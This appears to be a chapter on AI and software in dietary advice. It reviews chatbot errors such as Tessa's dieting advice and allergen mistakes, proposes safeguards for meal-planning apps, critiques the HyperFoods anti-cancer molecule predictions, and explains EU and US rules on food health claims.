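Current chatbots seem to handle the question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026), Illingworth put it to four of them and found that none suggested bromide, although their answers had gaps. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Four chatbots on one day are a small sample, and a safe answer about bromide is weak evidence of how they handle other salt substitutes. The usual one in shops, potassium chloride, is fine for most people but dangerous for some with kidney disease.

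The best-known eating-disorder case is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered on its website. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, tried it. By her account in WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), it recommended losing 1 to 2 pounds a week with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 kcal and no more than 2,000 kcal a day. Many adult diet programmes give the same advice, and a 500 kcal daily deficit is the usual rule of thumb for losing a pound a week, but the advice was entirely wrong for users of an eating-disorder website. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots.

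Tessa's designers had built it to choose only from replies written in advance. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that let it generate new ones. Cass says its contract with NEDA covered the change, but NEDA says nobody told it. An earlier complaint, in October 2022, was about advice to replace an "unhealthy" snack with fruit. Cass said that text came from the prewritten script, but the psychologist who led the design team denied that they had written it. So generative AI may not have produced every bad reply. The screenshots show Tessa's replies to testers. It is unknown how many vulnerable people received such advice or how it affected them.

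General chatbots have made similar mistakes. Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 and a Claude model around the start of 2024, using ten scripted personas of children aged 10 to 15. Two of the personas were underweight and wanted to lose weight quickly and in secret. The chatbots discouraged drastic steps and suggested talking to trusted adults and health professionals. But they did not ask for more information, and across the conversations they included tips for eating less, such as drinking water to avoid snacking.

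Software may no longer have difficulty recognising an eating disorder when it is given the symptoms. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT-5 appeared to identify eating disorders in written case descriptions more consistently than clinicians did. Those descriptions included the symptoms, but a person who asks for a 1,200 kcal menu gives almost no such information, so the software has to prompt for it.

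Evidence on whether chatbots cause eating disorders is thin. Most of the studies in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* are correlational. In one, a survey of 600 Pakistani students, those who saw more AI-generated content felt worse about their bodies. A purpose-built chatbot can help, though. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* describes a randomised trial of Therabot, which more than 70 specialists had spent 100,000 hours refining. After four weeks, its users had fewer eating-disorder symptoms than people on a waiting list, although a waiting list is a weak comparison.

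Clinicians also report harm that isn't published in journals. In the Oman Observer story, a dietitian in California describes a patient with bloating who, after many conversations with ChatGPT, ate only papaya, spinach, chicken and eggs for months. The patient lost a worrying amount of weight and some hair. The dietitian saw the result, but the story includes no transcript, and the patient may have taken the replies as more restrictive than they were.

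The best evidence on allergies comes from tests on invented patients. Niszczota and Rybicka (2023), in *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, asked for 56 diets that avoided particular allergens. Most were correct, but a nut-free diet included almond milk, according to Inverse. In a 2025 study summarised by the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology, more than half of ChatGPT's answers about food allergy contained an error, and 5% contained a critical one. One answer with a critical error recommended hypoallergenic formula in general for children with a confirmed milk allergy, although a few children react even to that.

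In a survey of 1,000 US adults published in January 2026, a third had used an AI tool for a nutrition or weight-loss plan. More than 500 readers told The New York Times about their experiences, and most were delighted. One kindergarten teacher with heart disease had Claude plan meals for the diet her cardiologist recommended and lost 10 pounds in two months. But happy readers are more likely to write in, and someone whose potassium is rising may feel well, so neither these stories nor the case reports show how often harm occurs.

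### Safeguards, in order

A developer can prevent many of these errors with four steps. The order matters, because a program can't enforce a potassium limit for someone with kidney disease until it has a record of the disease.

A short list of specific questions about health conditions works better than an open question such as "Anything else I should know?" The man with kidney stones took weeks to remember his doctor's advice, so an open question would probably not have prompted him to mention it.

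| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Do you have a food allergy or coeliac disease? | Exclude the food and everything made from it |
| Do you have kidney disease or kidney stones? | Use the limits from the user's own clinic and never invent them |
| Do you take insulin or another drug that can cause low blood sugar? | Show carbohydrate for each meal and make no sudden cuts |
| Are you pregnant or breastfeeding? | Offer no weight-loss plan; exclude raw-milk soft cheese, liver and similar risks |
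| Are you under 18? | Offer no calorie deficit |
| Have you ever had an eating disorder? | Hide calorie counts and weight targets |
| Which medicines do you take? | Check for known conflicts, such as grapefruit with some statins |

An unanswered question, like a blank in a nutrient table, means that the value is unknown. Connected medical records help, but an empty allergy field may only mean that nobody filled it in. The app should ask again from time to time, since people become pregnant and start new medicines.

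**The software should enforce hard limits in ordinary code**, not leave them to a prompt. For allergens, it needs a table that links each ingredient to what it contains, so that almond milk counts as a nut, tahini as sesame and Worcestershire sauce as fish. It also needs a list of permitted ingredients. In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner, which ran on an OpenAI model, produced recipes for toxic gas and poisonous jelly (SBS News, *Supermarket chatbot raises eyebrows after generating toxic gas, poisonous jelly recipes*). The planner carried a notice that no human reviewed the recipes. A list of permitted ingredients would have blocked them, and would also block sodium bromide.

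Shi and colleagues suggest using the language model for the conversation and an optimiser for the calculations, like the linear programme that chose between soup and pasta earlier. Their example patient needs 92 g of protein with at most 850 mg of phosphorus, which allows 9.2 mg of phosphorus per gram of protein. By USDA's figures, lentils have about 11.4 mg per gram, chicken breast about 7.4 and egg white about 1.4. Getting all the protein from lentils would put the total phosphorus over the limit, although the body absorbs less of the phosphorus in legumes. The optimiser might find no solution for a vegan patient, and it must then report that instead of relaxing a limit without notice.

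An app should refuse some requests or refer the person to a health professional. These include requests from a 15-year-old who wants to lose weight, a pregnant woman who asks for a calorie deficit, and anyone who wants to lose weight in secret. Stephanie Partridge, a nutrition researcher at the University of Sydney, told Science News Explores that teenagers shouldn't restrict calories without supervision from health professionals. If someone on dialysis already has limits from a dietitian, the app can suggest dinners within those limits but shouldn't set them.

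Refusing too much deprives some people of useful help. In the Times story, a doctor with no ideas for vegan protein sent a 76-year-old patient to ChatGPT, and she got useful menus. A flat refusal may also send a determined teenager to a less careful chatbot. A good referral names a service that exists and can answer. Sheen and colleagues found that the chatbots mentioned trusted adults but no regulated source such as Britain's National Health Service. The developer also has to keep the details current. NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, just as it began promoting Tessa.

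Software must check the text of the final plan against a database, because a language model may change a portion or add a garnish while it writes the explanation the user will see. The software reads the foods and weights from the plan, recalculates the totals as for any recipe, and compares them with the limits. It should reject a kidney patient's plan if an ingredient has no potassium value, and any plan in which a dish such as "Chinese bun" has no ingredients to look up. This catches arithmetic errors, but it can catch a plan that is unsuitable for the user only if the first step produced the right limit.

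Tests have to deliberately include rare cases, such as users with allergies. Even if a planner produces 300 nut-free plans in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The Kazakh planner had no failures across 10,000 simulated users, which is stronger evidence, but only if many of those users had an allergy and the dish database labels allergens correctly.

A developer should repeat the tests whenever the model changes. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the highest-risk group was pregnant women for four models but people with type 2 diabetes for GPT-5, so a test of last year's model may have focused on the wrong users. The chatbot Tessa used only prewritten replies when it passed its original evaluation, and a later software upgrade let it write its own.

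## Predicting disease benefits from food compounds

Some software uses the chemicals in a food other than its nutrients to predict which diseases the food will help prevent. In the best-known attempt, *HyperFoods*, Veselkov, Gonzalez and colleagues (2019) compared thousands of food molecules with approved drugs and identified about 110 that resembled cancer drugs. A year later, the project had a cookbook that gave the number of "anti-cancer molecules" in each dish.

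Such a count is a computed benefit, because nobody had watched people eat the dishes and recorded who developed cancer.

### How HyperFoods scores a molecule

Most drugs work by binding to particular proteins, which in turn affect other proteins. Veselkov's team reasoned that a food molecule that disturbs the same part of this network of proteins as cancer drugs do might affect cancer in a similar way. Laboratory research on a single food compound takes months or years, while databases already list the protein targets of thousands of molecules.

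The food molecules came from FooDB, the large Canadian database of chemicals in food. The paper's abstract lists 7,962 molecules and the main text 7,692, so one figure probably has two digits swapped. The researchers looked up each molecule's protein targets in the STITCH database and found 20 to 30 on average. They placed these targets on a map of 20,256 human proteins with about 11 million links between them.

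A molecule with no known targets cannot get a score. The targets of most bioactive compounds in food are still unknown, according to the 2026 review *Machine Learning Approaches for Compound–Target Interaction Prediction*. A food may therefore rank low only because few people have studied its chemicals.

The next step, a random walk with restart, spreads a molecule's effect from its direct targets to nearby proteins. Imagine a walker who starts on one of the targets. At each step the walker either follows a random link to a neighbouring protein or, with probability c, jumps back to a starting target. After many steps, the chance of finding the walker on each protein settles, and that chance becomes the protein's score. The formula for each step is:

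pᵢ = (1 − c) × pᵢ₋₁W + c × p₀

The list pᵢ gives the chance that the walker is on each protein after step i, and p₀ is the starting list. W is a table of the chances of moving from one protein to another. If a protein has four links, for example, the walker follows each with a chance of one quarter.

Suppose there are only three proteins, linked in a chain A–B–C, and a molecule binds only to A. Let c be 0.2, the highest value the team tried.

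| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| After step 3 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Final scores | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

In step 1, the walker moves to B with a chance of 0.8 or restarts at A with a chance of 0.2. In step 2, the 0.8 on B shrinks to 0.64 and splits equally between A and C, while A gains another 0.2 from restarts. C ends with a score of 0.18 although the molecule does not bind to it. B scores higher than the real target, A, because it has more links. As the restart chance c falls, the starting point matters less, and near zero the scores approach 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 whichever protein the molecule binds to.

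The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on 199 drugs developed for cancer and 1,692 drugs with no known link to it. The classifier weights each protein so that the weighted total of a drug's protein scores is high for cancer drugs and low for others. The proteins with the most influence help to control cell division, which makes biological sense.

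The team divided the drugs into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been tested. The best version correctly classified 84% of the cancer drugs and 90% of the others.

The team then put the food molecules through the same steps and averaged the results of the 700 best versions to give each molecule an "anti-cancer likeness" between 0 and 1. The researchers removed toxic and cancer-promoting molecules by hand, along with some that are part of normal cell metabolism, which left about 110 with a score above 0.7.

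A food's rank depends on how many of these molecules FooDB lists for it. *Supplementary Information for HyperFoods*, by Veselkov, Gonzalez Pigorini and colleagues, ranks tea first with 17, followed by carrots, grapes, dill and wild celery with 12 each. Lentils and spinach have two each.

### How many of the hits are right?

A classifier that recognises 84% of cancer drugs can still be wrong about half of the drugs it flags, because the share of correct hits depends on how common cancer drugs are among those tested (the base rate). The table applies the 84% and 90% figures to the drugs in the test, then to the food molecules, assuming that 1% of them really act like cancer drugs.

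| | Drugs | Food molecules, if 1% are active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 199 | 80 |
| Inactive | 1,692 | 7,882 |
| Active and flagged (84%) | 167 | 67 |
| Inactive but flagged (10%) | 169 | 788 |
| Share of hits that are right | 50% | 8% |

Among the drugs, about half of the hits are right. Among the food molecules, only one in 13 would be right, because the 10% error rate applies to a much larger group. Nobody knows the real share of active molecules in food, but if it were 5%, about 31% of the hits would be right.

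The paper reports an F-score of 0.86 for the classifier, a measure that combines the share of cancer drugs found with the share of hits that are correct. That score is consistent with a test on equal numbers of cancer drugs and other drugs. With the real mix of drugs, the same accuracy on each group gives an F-score of about 0.62.

The HyperFoods list uses a cut-off of 0.7, stricter than the default of 0.5 used in this calculation, so the 84% and 90% do not apply to it. A stricter cut-off usually removes more wrong hits than right ones, so the share of correct hits is probably higher than the 8% in the table. But the true rate among the 110 is unknown, and two equally convincing lists could differ widely in accuracy. If the model found 40 of the 80 active molecules at 0.7 and wrongly flagged 1% of the inactive ones, it would produce 119 hits, a third of them right. If it found only 16 and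 wrongly flagged 1.2%, it would produce 111 hits, one in seven of them right.

Some of the same researchers later retested the original design on a slightly larger set of drugs (Gonzalez, Gong and colleagues, 2021, *Predicting anticancer hyperfoods with graph convolutional networks*). The design found 75% of the cancer drugs and correctly rejected 87% of the others, and 39% of the drugs it labelled as cancer drugs actually were. The drop from the 2019 results is not surprising, because the 2019 team chose its best version from many combinations of settings, and choosing this way inflates the result.

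Although the random walk is central to the method, the F-score was 52% whether the classifier used the walk or only the direct targets. The walk did improve the overall ranking of the drugs.

All these rates come from drugs, and food molecules may behave differently. STITCH takes some of its links from published papers, so a plant compound that many laboratories have tested on cancer cells may have more recorded links to cancer proteins. Its high score would then partly reflect how much the compound has been studied.

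The paper's supplement cites laboratory evidence for the molecules that score above 0.9, such as studies in which they slowed the growth of cancer cells. This evidence does not independently confirm the predictions, because the researchers had dropped compounds with little support in the literature. Any list filtered this way would look well supported, even if the model had chosen the candidates at random.

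### Dose, direction and mistaken identity

Veselkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores concentration. Each direct target starts with the same weight whether a food contains a gram of the molecule or a trace. Lentils and soya beans both get a point for genistein, a compound that resembles oestrogen, although soya beans contain far more of it. The amount in a given food also varies from batch to batch.

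Almost anything affects cells in a dish at a high enough concentration. *Phytochemicals in Pancreatic Cancer Treatment*, a 2023 analysis of published tests on human pancreatic cancer cells, reported that resveratrol, curcumin and several other plant compounds were toxic to the cells at concentrations of 10 to 100 micromolar or above. When Manach and colleagues reviewed 97 human studies in 2005, they found that 50 mg of a polyphenol typically led to 0 to 4 micromolar of its breakdown products in the blood. A meal may therefore never produce the concentration that worked in the laboratory.

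The same analysis includes indole-3-carbinol, a compound from cabbage and related plants that is one of HyperFoods' strongest predictions, with an anti-cancer likeness of 0.98. At the concentrations tested, it mostly failed to kill the pancreatic cells. It may act differently on other cancers, or in ways that a test of cell death cannot detect.

The method also does not distinguish molecules that block a protein from those that stimulate it. In the three-protein example, a molecule that switches A off and one that switches A on both start at 1, 0, 0 and end with the same scores. This matters because tamoxifen treats some breast cancers by blocking the oestrogen receptor, while oestrogen stimulates the same receptor and can help those tumours grow.

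Veselkov and colleagues give the example of chromium picolinate, a supplement that scored highly. It may lower insulin levels, which could work against cancer, but it can also damage DNA, which could cause cancer. They write that the model is good at finding both anti-cancer and cancer-promoting compounds, so they had to remove the harmful ones by hand. This works only for molecules already known to be harmful.

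It also missed some. The published list still gives diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that it reports in gram beans, a likeness of 0.92. In 1971, US regulators told doctors to stop prescribing this drug to pregnant women because it had caused a rare vaginal cancer in their daughters. No bean makes diethylstilbestrol, so the entry is probably a database error.

Sage has a similar problem. One of its eight molecules is listed as "6-Oxocamphor/topotecan" and has a perfect score of 1.00. Topotecan is a manufactured chemotherapy drug, and the supporting evidence in the supplement is about topotecan. The database seems to have merged the drug with a plant chemical, and the software correctly classified topotecan as a cancer drug.

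*PhyteByte* (Westerman, Harrington and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach that avoids some of these faults. The software starts with one protein and compares the chemical structures of food molecules with those of known drugs to find molecules likely to activate the protein or, separately, to block it. It also reports how much of the molecule each food contains if FooDB has a figure.

Westerman and colleagues tried the tool on PPARG, the target of a class of diabetes drugs. Of the ten best food molecules, only sesamin in sesame had a recorded amount, which ranged from 63 to 645 mg per 100 g. The top hit was pirinixic acid, a laboratory drug supposedly found in peas and wheat. The FooDB record lists it as a synonym of a plant hormone, a mix-up much like the one in sage. Westerman and colleagues call their results putative and say that experiments or population studies must confirm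 at least some of them before anyone uses the tool for dietary advice.

### From a likeness score to a cookbook

Veselkov's team makes a similar case for HyperFoods as a way to generate hypotheses. Laboratories cannot test thousands of molecules, but they can use a ranked list to choose which to test first. The paper describes the molecules as "putative" and says that significant future work is needed to validate and measure the effects of the foods. A list with many wrong entries can still help laboratories choose what to test. If one entry in ten is right, a laboratory has a much better chance of success than if it picks molecules at random from a set where one in a hundred is right.

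The same paper also uses much stronger language. Its title refers to "cancer-beating molecules", and its abstract describes their expected capacity as comparable to that of approved cancer drugs. "Cancer-beating" describes an effect on a disease, while the more careful term, anti-cancer likeness, describes a resemblance between protein scores.

Publicity for the *Hyperfoods Cookbook* (2020) still used the stronger version of the claim. Kitchen Theory, a London design studio run by Jozef Youssef, a chef and co-author of the 2019 paper, published the free book. It credits researchers from Imperial and Yale and the team behind DreamLab, a Vodafone Foundation app that ran the calculations on volunteers' phones overnight.

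Imperial College London announced the book as a collection of recipes that use "ingredients with anti-cancer molecules", with the number of such molecules in each dish. Its news item also says the team analysed more than 8,000 everyday foods, but in the paper, the team analysed nearly 8,000 molecules and mapped them to just over 250 foods.

In *Eat yourself healthier with these AI-inspired 'hyperfoods' recipes* (2020), Vodafone made the strongest health claims, telling readers that carrots, celery and other ingredients contain molecules that "actively fight or prevent disease", much as medical drugs do. It also encouraged them to enjoy a cranberry cocktail and carrot cake, saying this would help their bodies fight disease.

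Two of the recipes appeared in a Metro newspaper article, *Hyperfoods* (2020), with the number of molecules in each ingredient. They show that the count depends little on the food being served.

One is a tea and citrus semifreddo, a frozen dessert. Its listed ingredients add up to 54 molecules:

| Ingredient | Amount | Molecules counted |
|---|---|---|
| Black tea | 10 g | 17 |
| Orange zest | 10 g | 10 |
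| Cloves | 1 g | 7 |
| Lemon and lime zest | 20 g | 7 |
| Mandarin zest | 10 g | 5 |
| Walnuts | 25 g | 4 |
| Dark chocolate | 25 g | 4 |

Many of these are duplicates. Quercetin, a common plant pigment, counts six times, and the dessert has about 34 different molecules according to the supplement's lists. The cook steeps the tea, zest and cloves in cream and then strains them out, which removes some of the molecules. The recipe's 300 ml of whipping cream and 50 g of sugar do not affect the count.

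The other recipe is a kimchi pancake, whose ingredient scores add up to 96. Carrot and dill each score 12, although the kimchi contains 200 g of carrot and only 10 g of dill. The pancake batter uses 150 g of the roughly 1.5 kg of kimchi, so it contains about 1 g of dill.

By the same method, the lentil soup from the earlier sections would score 9, with two molecules each for the lentils and spinach and five for the tomatoes. If the software matched olive oil to olives, which have eight, the soup would score 17, as much as tea. One of the tomato molecules is the hormone progesterone, but the supplement's evidence for it concerns progesterone given as a drug, not traces in a vegetable. Ranking recipes by this count would mostly favour those with long ingredient lists and plenty of herbs and spices.

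The cookbook carries a disclaimer. According to Imperial, the book is not a source of medical advice, the relationship between food components and health is still an emerging field, and more clinical research is needed. Kitchen Theory's *HYPERFOODS*, the project's web page, says that the book is meant to raise awareness of food's medical potential and is not a dietary guide. Youssef adds that researchers are still far from offering prescription diets. But someone who sees "Cloves (7)" beside a recipe will probably read the 7 as a measure of benefit, and the disclaimer does not explain that it is the number of database entries.

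### Later versions and reuse

In 2021, Gonzalez and colleagues replaced the random walk with a graph neural network, a model that learns how to spread a molecule's effect through the protein map. It found 71% of the cancer drugs, and 65% of its hits were correct, compared with 39% for the random walk. A simpler neural network without the map did almost as well, with an F-score of 67% compared with 68%, so most of the gain may have come from the better classifier.

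The new model's food predictions show the problem of direction more plainly than the old one's. Among 20 additional molecules with a likeness of at least 0.9 were genistein and pterostilbene, a compound in grapes and blueberries that has shown some promise in the laboratory. The list also included:

- a substance that forms when meat and fish cook at high heat, which Gonzalez and colleagues describe as a food-related mutagen (it damages DNA)
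- bisphenol A, a contaminant from plastic containers
- methylarsonite, an arsenic compound
- platinum, probably because several chemotherapy drugs contain it

The drug results had the same fault. The model gave estrone sulfate, a form of oestrogen, a 99.99% probability of being a cancer drug. Breast cancer patients tend to have raised levels of it, and researchers have tried to treat the disease by blocking it. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a molecule with a high score could either prevent cancer or cause it. A recommender that used these scores without a human check could therefore promote charred meat as an anti-cancer food.

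Laponogov, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) also applied the method to COVID-19 in *Network machine learning maps phytochemically rich "Hyperfoods" to fight COVID-19*. They ranked molecules by how closely their protein scores matched those of the virus, and selected 52 from food. The resulting "antiviral hyperfoods" included blackcurrants, cabbage, apples, onions and garlic. Unlike the team's earlier ranking of foods, this one took into account the relative amounts of the molecules, although the researchers say it is unclear whether the levels are high enough to have an effect.

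The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's success rates on effective drugs and on other drugs, was 80 to 84.9%. The team compared only 49 drugs that had experimental evidence against the virus with 1,181 to 4,260 others, depending on the settings. If the model classified 80% of each group correctly, it would correctly flag about 39 drugs and wrongly flag 236 to 852, so only 4 to 14% of the drugs it flagged would be right.

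Laponogov and colleagues called for a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of their findings, but none seems to have followed. According to a 2026 review of coronavirus treatments, *Drugs against broad-spectrum of coronaviruses*, many computer predictions about plant compounds still need experimental confirmation.

Others have since reused the cancer predictions as data. Park, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *FlavorGraph*, built a network of ingredients and chemicals to suggest foods that go well together. It includes 84 "drug compounds" from HyperFoods and 386 links between them and ingredients. These links make up only 0.3% of the network's total, so they can hardly affect which foods it pairs. But they appear in the network as facts about ingredients, without the likeness scores or the warning about concentration, and a developer who downloads it could easily build a "cancer-fighting" filter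 from them.

Scientific reviews can also overstate these predictions. *Unlocking the Power of Plant-Derived Natural Products*, a 2026 review of plant compounds for dementia, describes all 7,692 molecules as having the same mechanisms of action as approved cancer therapies, but the 2019 paper predicted that about 110 of them resemble those therapies. The review also reports a 2023 study that used the same method to find compounds in olive oil that might slow Alzheimer's disease, and presents this kind of analysis as a way to choose plants for treatment.

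### Tests on cells and people

No trial of the HyperFoods list or the cookbook's recipes seems to have been published as of 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies of the same foods done for other reasons.

*Exploring the therapeutic potential of edible vegetables, fruits, and spices against cancer* (2024) describes a laboratory screen of 68 foods, in which tomato, pointed gourd, Indian spinach, guava, lemon peel and coriander significantly slowed the growth of cervical, kidney and lung cancer cells. Five of the six are on the HyperFoods list, but this is weak support for the list because it has more than 200 foods. The molecule counts for these five range from one for Indian spinach to nine for guava and coriander, so the count did little to predict which foods would work.

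The screen used a common test in which a dye changes colour according to how active the cells are. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism-Driven and Clinically Focused Development of Botanical Foods as Multitarget Anticancer Medicine*, explain that this test is weak evidence by itself because a substance that kills cancer cells may kill healthy cells just as well, and plant extracts can give false results in colour tests. Digestion, gut bacteria and the liver also change food compounds before they reach a tumour.

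Wang's team at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, has spent 20 years studying foods as possible cancer medicines. The researchers think there is some validity to claims about "anticancer super foods", but they report that encouraging laboratory results have not led to clinical success and that the US Food and Drug Administration has never approved a food-derived botanical product as a cancer medicine. Veselkov and colleagues point out that many cancer drugs originated in plants, but manufacturers purify those molecules and often modify them, and patients receive a known dose.

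A food compound that seems likely to prevent a disease can have the opposite effect. People who ate more beta-carotene, which is found in carrots, had less lung cancer. But in a Finnish trial of 29,133 male smokers, published in 1994, those who took 20 mg a day as a supplement had 18% more lung cancer than those who did not. The trial tested a pill in smokers, so it does not show that carrots are harmful.

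Trials with real vegetables are rarer. In 2020, Parsons and colleagues reported on 478 men with early prostate cancer, half of whom received telephone coaching to eat at least seven portions of vegetables a day, including tomatoes and vegetables from the cabbage family. Over two years, cancer progressed as often in the coached men as in the others. The diet might still help prevent cancer, which can take decades to develop.

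The evidence for tea, the top HyperFood, is also mixed. Veselkov and colleagues cite analyses that link green tea to later cancer onset and less recurrence. A 2020 Cochrane review by Filippini and colleagues covered 142 studies, most of them observational, and found inconsistent evidence on whether green tea affects cancer risk.

Cancer organisations give advice about whole diets rather than making promises about single foods. Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Cancer Mythbusters* says that studies of individual superfoods mostly use cells or animals and that none of these foods has been proven to prevent cancer by itself. Nebraska Medicine's *How superfoods work (plus a list of the best superfoods)* says that "No single food can fight cancer by itself", but adds that a variety of colourful plant foods may protect cells.

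The recipes in World Cancer Research Fund's *Enjoy Greens cookbook 2023* (2023) follow the charity's general recommendations, such as filling at least three quarters of the plate with vegetables, fruit, wholegrains and pulses. This advice rests mainly on studies of the health of people who eat this way, not on identifying which molecules in the food are responsible. The book's lentil soup would therefore still fit the advice if every molecule on the HyperFoods list turned out to be useless. Most of the evidence is observational, though, and no diet can guarantee the "cancer-free life" that the charity hopes its readers will have.

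Publicity for HyperFoods also made diet look more powerful than it is. According to the Imperial news item, good dietary and lifestyle choices could prevent almost half of all cancers, but figures like this usually cover smoking as well as food. In a 2018 analysis of UK cancers, Brown and colleagues attributed 38% to avoidable causes. Smoking accounted for 15 percentage points, excess weight for 6 and too little fibre for about 3. They attributed none of this to particular ingredients such as dill or cloves.

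People who already have cancer face a further risk. Wang's team warns that plant compounds can change how quickly the liver breaks down drugs, which may raise them to toxic levels or weaken their effect. HyperFoods did not assess such interactions. Stacy Kennedy, a nutritionist at Dana-Farber, considers turmeric in a soup a good choice but says a concentrated supplement might be risky for some patients, for example during radiotherapy. If a user mentions cancer treatment, a recommender can still suggest the soup for dinner, but it should refer the user to their treatment team for questions about supplements and "anti-cancer" ingredients.

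## What evidence and law require of a health claim

The free HyperFoods cookbook, whose publishers sold no food, printed the count of "anti-cancer molecules" beside each ingredient. A shop that put the same count on a jar of cloves would need evidence from people who had eaten cloves, and in the European Union it would also need permission before making the claim.

The law distinguishes nutrition claims from health claims, though software often puts both in one sentence. A nutrition claim describes what a food contains, such as "source of iron". A health claim links a food or one of its constituents to health, such as "iron reduces tiredness".

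### What each kind of evidence supports

Cocoa flavanols, a group of the flavanols discussed earlier, are a useful example because researchers have done every kind of study on them that matters for a health claim.

| Evidence | Findings for cocoa flavanols | Statement it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | A laboratory measures 200 mg in a cocoa drink | "Contains 200 mg of cocoa flavanols" |
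| Laboratory mechanism | Flavanols raise levels of nitric oxide, a gas that relaxes blood vessels | "Worth testing in people" |
| Observational association | British adults with more of a flavanol biomarker in their urine had lower blood pressure | "People who consume more flavanols tend to have lower blood pressure" |
| Randomised trials that measure the body | Arteries widened more easily in people who had cocoa flavanols every day | "Helps maintain the elasticity of blood vessels" |
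| Randomised trials that count disease | Slightly fewer heart attacks and strokes, but the difference could be chance | None yet about preventing heart disease |

The last row comes from COSMOS, a trial of 21,442 older US adults, partly funded by Mars, that Sesso and colleagues published in 2022. Half took a cocoa extract with 500 mg of flavanols a day. Over about three and a half years, they had 10% fewer cardiovascular events than the placebo group, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% fewer to 2% more. Deaths from cardiovascular disease were 27% lower, but that was a secondary result, which is more likely to be due to chance. A company could fairly call this evidence promising, but not say that cocoa prevents heart attacks.

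A trial also supports a claim only at the dose it tested. In 2012 Vaucher and colleagues gave 198 tired women with low iron stores but no anaemia either 80 mg of iron a day or a placebo. After 12 weeks, fatigue scores had fallen by 48% with iron and 29% with the placebo. A bowl of the lentil soup has 5.5 mg of iron, so matching the trial's dose would take about 15 bowls a day, and the body absorbs less iron from plants. The trial is good evidence for iron tablets in women like these, but very little evidence for the soup.

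### How regulators judged cocoa, kiwifruit and a spinach extract

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses health claims for the EU. It asks whether the applicant has defined the food precisely, whether the claimed effect is good for the body, and whether human studies show that the food causes the effect in the amount people would eat.

In 2010 EFSA found that the evidence did not establish an effect of cocoa flavanols on blood pressure. Two years later it accepted a narrower claim from the chocolate maker Barry Callebaut, based on trials that used ultrasound to measure how far an artery in the arm widened. The claim is on the EU's list of permitted health claims, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012). It applies only to cocoa drinks, dark chocolate, and capsules or tablets of cocoa extract that provide 200 mg of flavanols a day. An app can't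 attach it to tea or apples, although both contain flavanols.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the same constituent in 2023. It allowed a statement that high-flavanol cocoa powder may reduce the risk of cardiovascular disease, provided the label adds that the FDA found very limited evidence for this. The EU statement describes a smaller effect with more confidence.

Health claims are harder to establish for whole foods than for single compounds. Zespri, which sells kiwifruit, spent more than 15 years on research and cited 18 human studies in its application, according to Haslam's *Science vs politics* (Food Manufacture, 2026). EFSA's panel adopted a favourable opinion on 7 May 2021 (Turck, Castenmiller and colleagues, 2021, *Green kiwifruit (lat. Actinidia deliciosa var. Hayward) and maintenance of normal defecation*). The European Commission authorised the claim on 30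 July 2025, but changed EFSA's proposed wording, "maintenance of normal defecation", to refer to normal bowel function "by increasing stool frequency" (Haslam, 2026).

The conditions exclude most recipes. The claim covers fresh green kiwifruit, whole or just peeled and cut, with at least 200 g of flesh. If a recommender suggests a fruit salad for four with 200 g of kiwi, each person gets only 50 g, and a kiwi smoothie does not qualify.

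In October 2026, EFSA rejected Mimer Medical's claim that its spinach extract Appethyl prolonged satiety, the feeling of fullness. *EFSA rejects Appethyl health claim* (Hancocks, 2026) reports that EFSA saw no evidence linking longer satiety to a beneficial effect on the body. Feeling full for longer may help people eat less, but the company had to show that it benefited the body. Chatbots add similar claims to recipes, such as "The spinach will keep you full."

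### The European Union's rules

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006*. It defines a claim as any optional message, including pictures and symbols, that "states, suggests or implies" that a food has particular characteristics. The threshold is low enough that in 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that calling a wine "easily digestible" was a health claim. The regulation bans health claims for drinks above 1.2% alcohol.

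Companies may use a nutrition claim only if it is listed in the annex to the EU regulation and the food meets the conditions set there. Health claims must be authorised and on an EU list before companies can use them. Vague phrases such as "good for you" need a specific authorised claim beside them. A company that makes a health claim must also mention a varied diet and a healthy lifestyle, and state how much of the food is needed for the claimed effect. Where appropriate, it must warn people who should avoid the food.

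Some health claims are illegal even when evidence supports them. A seller may not suggest that not eating a food could harm someone's health, promise a rate or amount of weight loss, or cite an individual doctor's recommendation. An advertisement therefore can't say "Lose 2 kg a month with our soups".

Article 7 of the EU's food labelling law, *Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011* (2011), bans companies from claiming that a food can prevent, treat or cure a human disease. Regulation 1924/2006 makes one exception, for authorised claims that a food reduces a disease risk factor, such as high cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease. Such claims must come with a statement that the disease has several risk factors.

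A claim that the lentil soup "prevents anaemia" is banned. "Reduces a risk factor for anaemia" would need authorisation. "Iron contributes to normal formation of red blood cells and haemoglobin" is already authorised, but only for foods with enough iron.

The regulation also required the Commission to set nutrient profiles by 19 January 2009, so that very salty, sugary or fatty foods could not carry claims. The Commission missed the deadline. Without these profiles, a soup with 1.9 g of salt a bowl can advertise its fibre content.

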